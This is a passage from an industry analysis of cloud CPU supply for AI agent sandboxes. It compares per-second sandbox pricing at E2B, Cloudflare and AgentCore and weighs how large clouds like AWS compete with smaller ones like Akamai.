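Cloud companies are also still buying CPUs. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that Microsoft turned to AMD in July for large clusters of both CPUs and GPUs.

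Amazon doesn't expect the general shortage of capacity to end soon. In July, Jassy said that Amazon couldn't meet all demand in 2026 and expected the same in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). He raised the spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive. In October, he said that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it, but he was talking mainly about AI chips.

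AI developers therefore have good reason to reserve capacity early. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's rush for computing to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. A developer that has run short of capacity once may prefer to order too much.

The shortage has had little visible effect on published rental prices. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Amazon's price for a container's CPU and memory hardly changed between late 2025 and mid-2026. But large customers negotiate their own prices, and a cloud company that is short of CPUs can turn down orders, offer smaller discounts or ask for longer commitments without changing its price list.

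### Sandboxes that charge by the second

Most companies that build agents need far fewer CPUs than Anthropic or Meta, and many rent ready-made sandboxes. These sandboxes have to start quickly, keep customers' workloads separate, and cost little while the agent waits for the model to respond.

Many services use microVMs, which are small virtual machines with only basic hardware, such as a disk and a network connection. Ordinary containers on a server share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in it can expose other customers. A virtual machine is safer because it has its own operating system, but a conventional one can take many seconds to start. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running microVMs, can start one in about an eighth of a second and adds about 5 MB of memory use to each.

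Amazon developed Firecracker for services such as Lambda, which runs short pieces of code and charges for the time they take. Lambda now brings in over $1 billion a year, according to Millward. That is about 0.5% of AWS's revenue.

Sandbox companies differ in what they charge for. E2B, a startup that rents sandboxes for agents, charges by the second for all the CPU and memory a sandbox reserves. Cloudflare, a competitor of Akamai in content delivery, charges for reserved memory but only for the CPU time a sandbox uses. AgentCore charges for the CPU and memory a session uses, so it normally doesn't charge for CPU while the agent waits for the model.

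Suppose a session lasts one hour and reserves 2 vCPUs and 8 GB of memory. It keeps the vCPUs busy 5% of the time (2 × 0.05 = 0.1 vCPU-hours) and uses 0.8 GB of memory throughout. The table uses the companies' published prices from the end of 2025 and leaves out storage, network traffic and subscription fees.

| Service | CPU charge | Memory charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 vCPU-hours × $0.0504 = $0.101 | 8 GB × $0.0162 = $0.130 | $0.230 |
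| Cloudflare | 0.1 vCPU-hours × $0.072 = $0.007 | 8 GB × $0.009 = $0.072 | $0.079 |
| AgentCore | 0.1 vCPU-hours × $0.0895 = $0.009 | 0.8 GB × $0.00945 = $0.008 | $0.017 |

The same session costs about 14 times as much at E2B as at AgentCore, although AgentCore has the highest price per vCPU-hour. On CPU charges alone, E2B is cheaper than AgentCore for sessions that are busy more than 0.0504 / 0.0895 = 56% of the time. Few agents in the earlier studies come close to that. An E2B customer can reduce the bill by reserving less memory or pausing the sandbox during long waits.

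Charging only for use moves the cost of idle CPUs from the customer to the cloud company. The cloud company can afford this if it runs many sessions on the same cores, as DeepSeek does. It also has a strong reason to improve that sharing, because it can rent each core it saves to someone else.

A very large customer can pay less per session by renting whole servers. At 1.9 cents per vCPU-hour, 2 vCPUs with 8 GB would cost Anthropic about 3.8 cents an hour at Akamai, more than AgentCore charges for the session in the table. But ten sessions of 0.8 GB would fit in that memory and keep only one of the two vCPUs busy on average, so each would cost about 0.4 cents an hour. If quiet hours left the servers half full on average, each session would cost 0.8 cents, still about half of AgentCore's price. This helps explain why a company of Anthropic's size might sign a contract for raw capacity and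 write its own sandbox software.

Amazon is adding services that could make it harder for smaller customers to leave. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* describes a deal between OpenAI and Amazon to build a runtime that keeps an agent's state. Agents that depend on such a runtime may be difficult to move to another cloud. However, Amazon has previewed Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that enforces rules on what an agent may do and can run outside AWS.

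### Large and small clouds

Smaller clouds have an opportunity because CPU servers are easier to house than GPU racks. An NVL72 rack draws well over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while many older data centers can supply only about 10 kilowatts per rack. As a rough estimate, a large Venice chip with its memory, storage and fans needs about 1 kilowatt, so a 10-kilowatt rack could hold ten chips. The 19,500 chips in the middle estimate for Anthropic's contract would need about 20 megawatts and could fit in ten older sites with 200 racks each.

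For coding sandboxes, the sites can also be far from the GPUs. Akamai, Cloudflare and similar companies have older buildings, but so does Amazon, which has been running data centers for two decades and could use its older sites in the same way.

A power shortage is also a weak reason for a large cloud company to turn down CPU customers. A server with eight H100 GPUs draws up to about 10 kilowatts and rents for about $55 an hour, or $5.50 an hour per kilowatt. A Venice chip with 512 vCPUs, each rented at 1.9 cents an hour, would bring in almost $10 an hour and draw about 1 kilowatt. Even at half that price, the CPUs would earn nearly as much per kilowatt as the GPUs. This comparison leaves out costs, and newer GPUs may earn more, but a shortage of chips or memory is a better explanation for Amazon's refusal to sell all of its Graviton capacity.

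So far, the large clouds have gained much more than the small ones. AWS's third-quarter revenue was $13 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase larger than the total Anthropic will pay Akamai over seven years. Akamai's cloud infrastructure revenue grew 34%, slightly more slowly than AWS's and from a base hundreds of times smaller. The case for smaller clouds depends mostly on contracts that have not yet produced revenue.

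Investors did not take the Akamai contract as a sign that similar companies would soon get one. Moadel reports that Cloudflare's shares rose by only 1% on the morning after the announcement. CoreWeave's shares also rose by 1%, though it mainly rents out GPUs and was less likely to benefit.

The large clouds have an advantage with ordinary businesses because they already store those businesses' data. Jassy says customers want AI to run near their applications and data, and that AWS holds more of these than anyone else. An agent that searches a company's databases all day will probably work best in the data center that holds them. This advantage matters less for Anthropic's coding agents, whose sandboxes often need only a copy of a software project.

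Many businesses also use more than one cloud. Scott Morrell, who runs the technology services company Centroid Systems, told Millward that about 40% of the company's new work combines Oracle's cloud with another, such as AWS or Azure. But these are all large clouds, so this doesn't show that customers are moving work to small ones.

Amazon's greatest advantage in CPUs may be its own Graviton chips, which it advertises as having up to 40% better price-performance than x86 CPUs. If that is right, the same work costs as little as 1 / 1.4 = 71% as much on Graviton. Amazon also has room to cut prices, since AWS had an operating margin of 39% in the third quarter, while Akamai expects roughly 30% from its new contracts. AWS's margin covers all its services, so its margin on CPUs alone could be quite different.

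Jassy also argues that the companies he calls neoclouds, which mainly rent out GPUs, have higher costs. He said a cloud company that relies on neoclouds has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one with long leases on its data centers. This is a poor argument against Akamai, which is itself leasing data center space and buying servers for Anthropic. Akamai does take a longer risk on the hardware, because Anthropic's contract runs for seven years and Amazon expects servers to last five or six.

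Smaller clouds could eventually buy Amazon's CPUs as well. Jassy plans to sell Trainium chips outside AWS in 2027. In December, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) argued that Amazon has a strong case for selling Graviton CPUs the same way, because other chip makers charge such high markups. Amazon would then earn money from CPUs in its competitors' data centers but lose part of its cost advantage over them.
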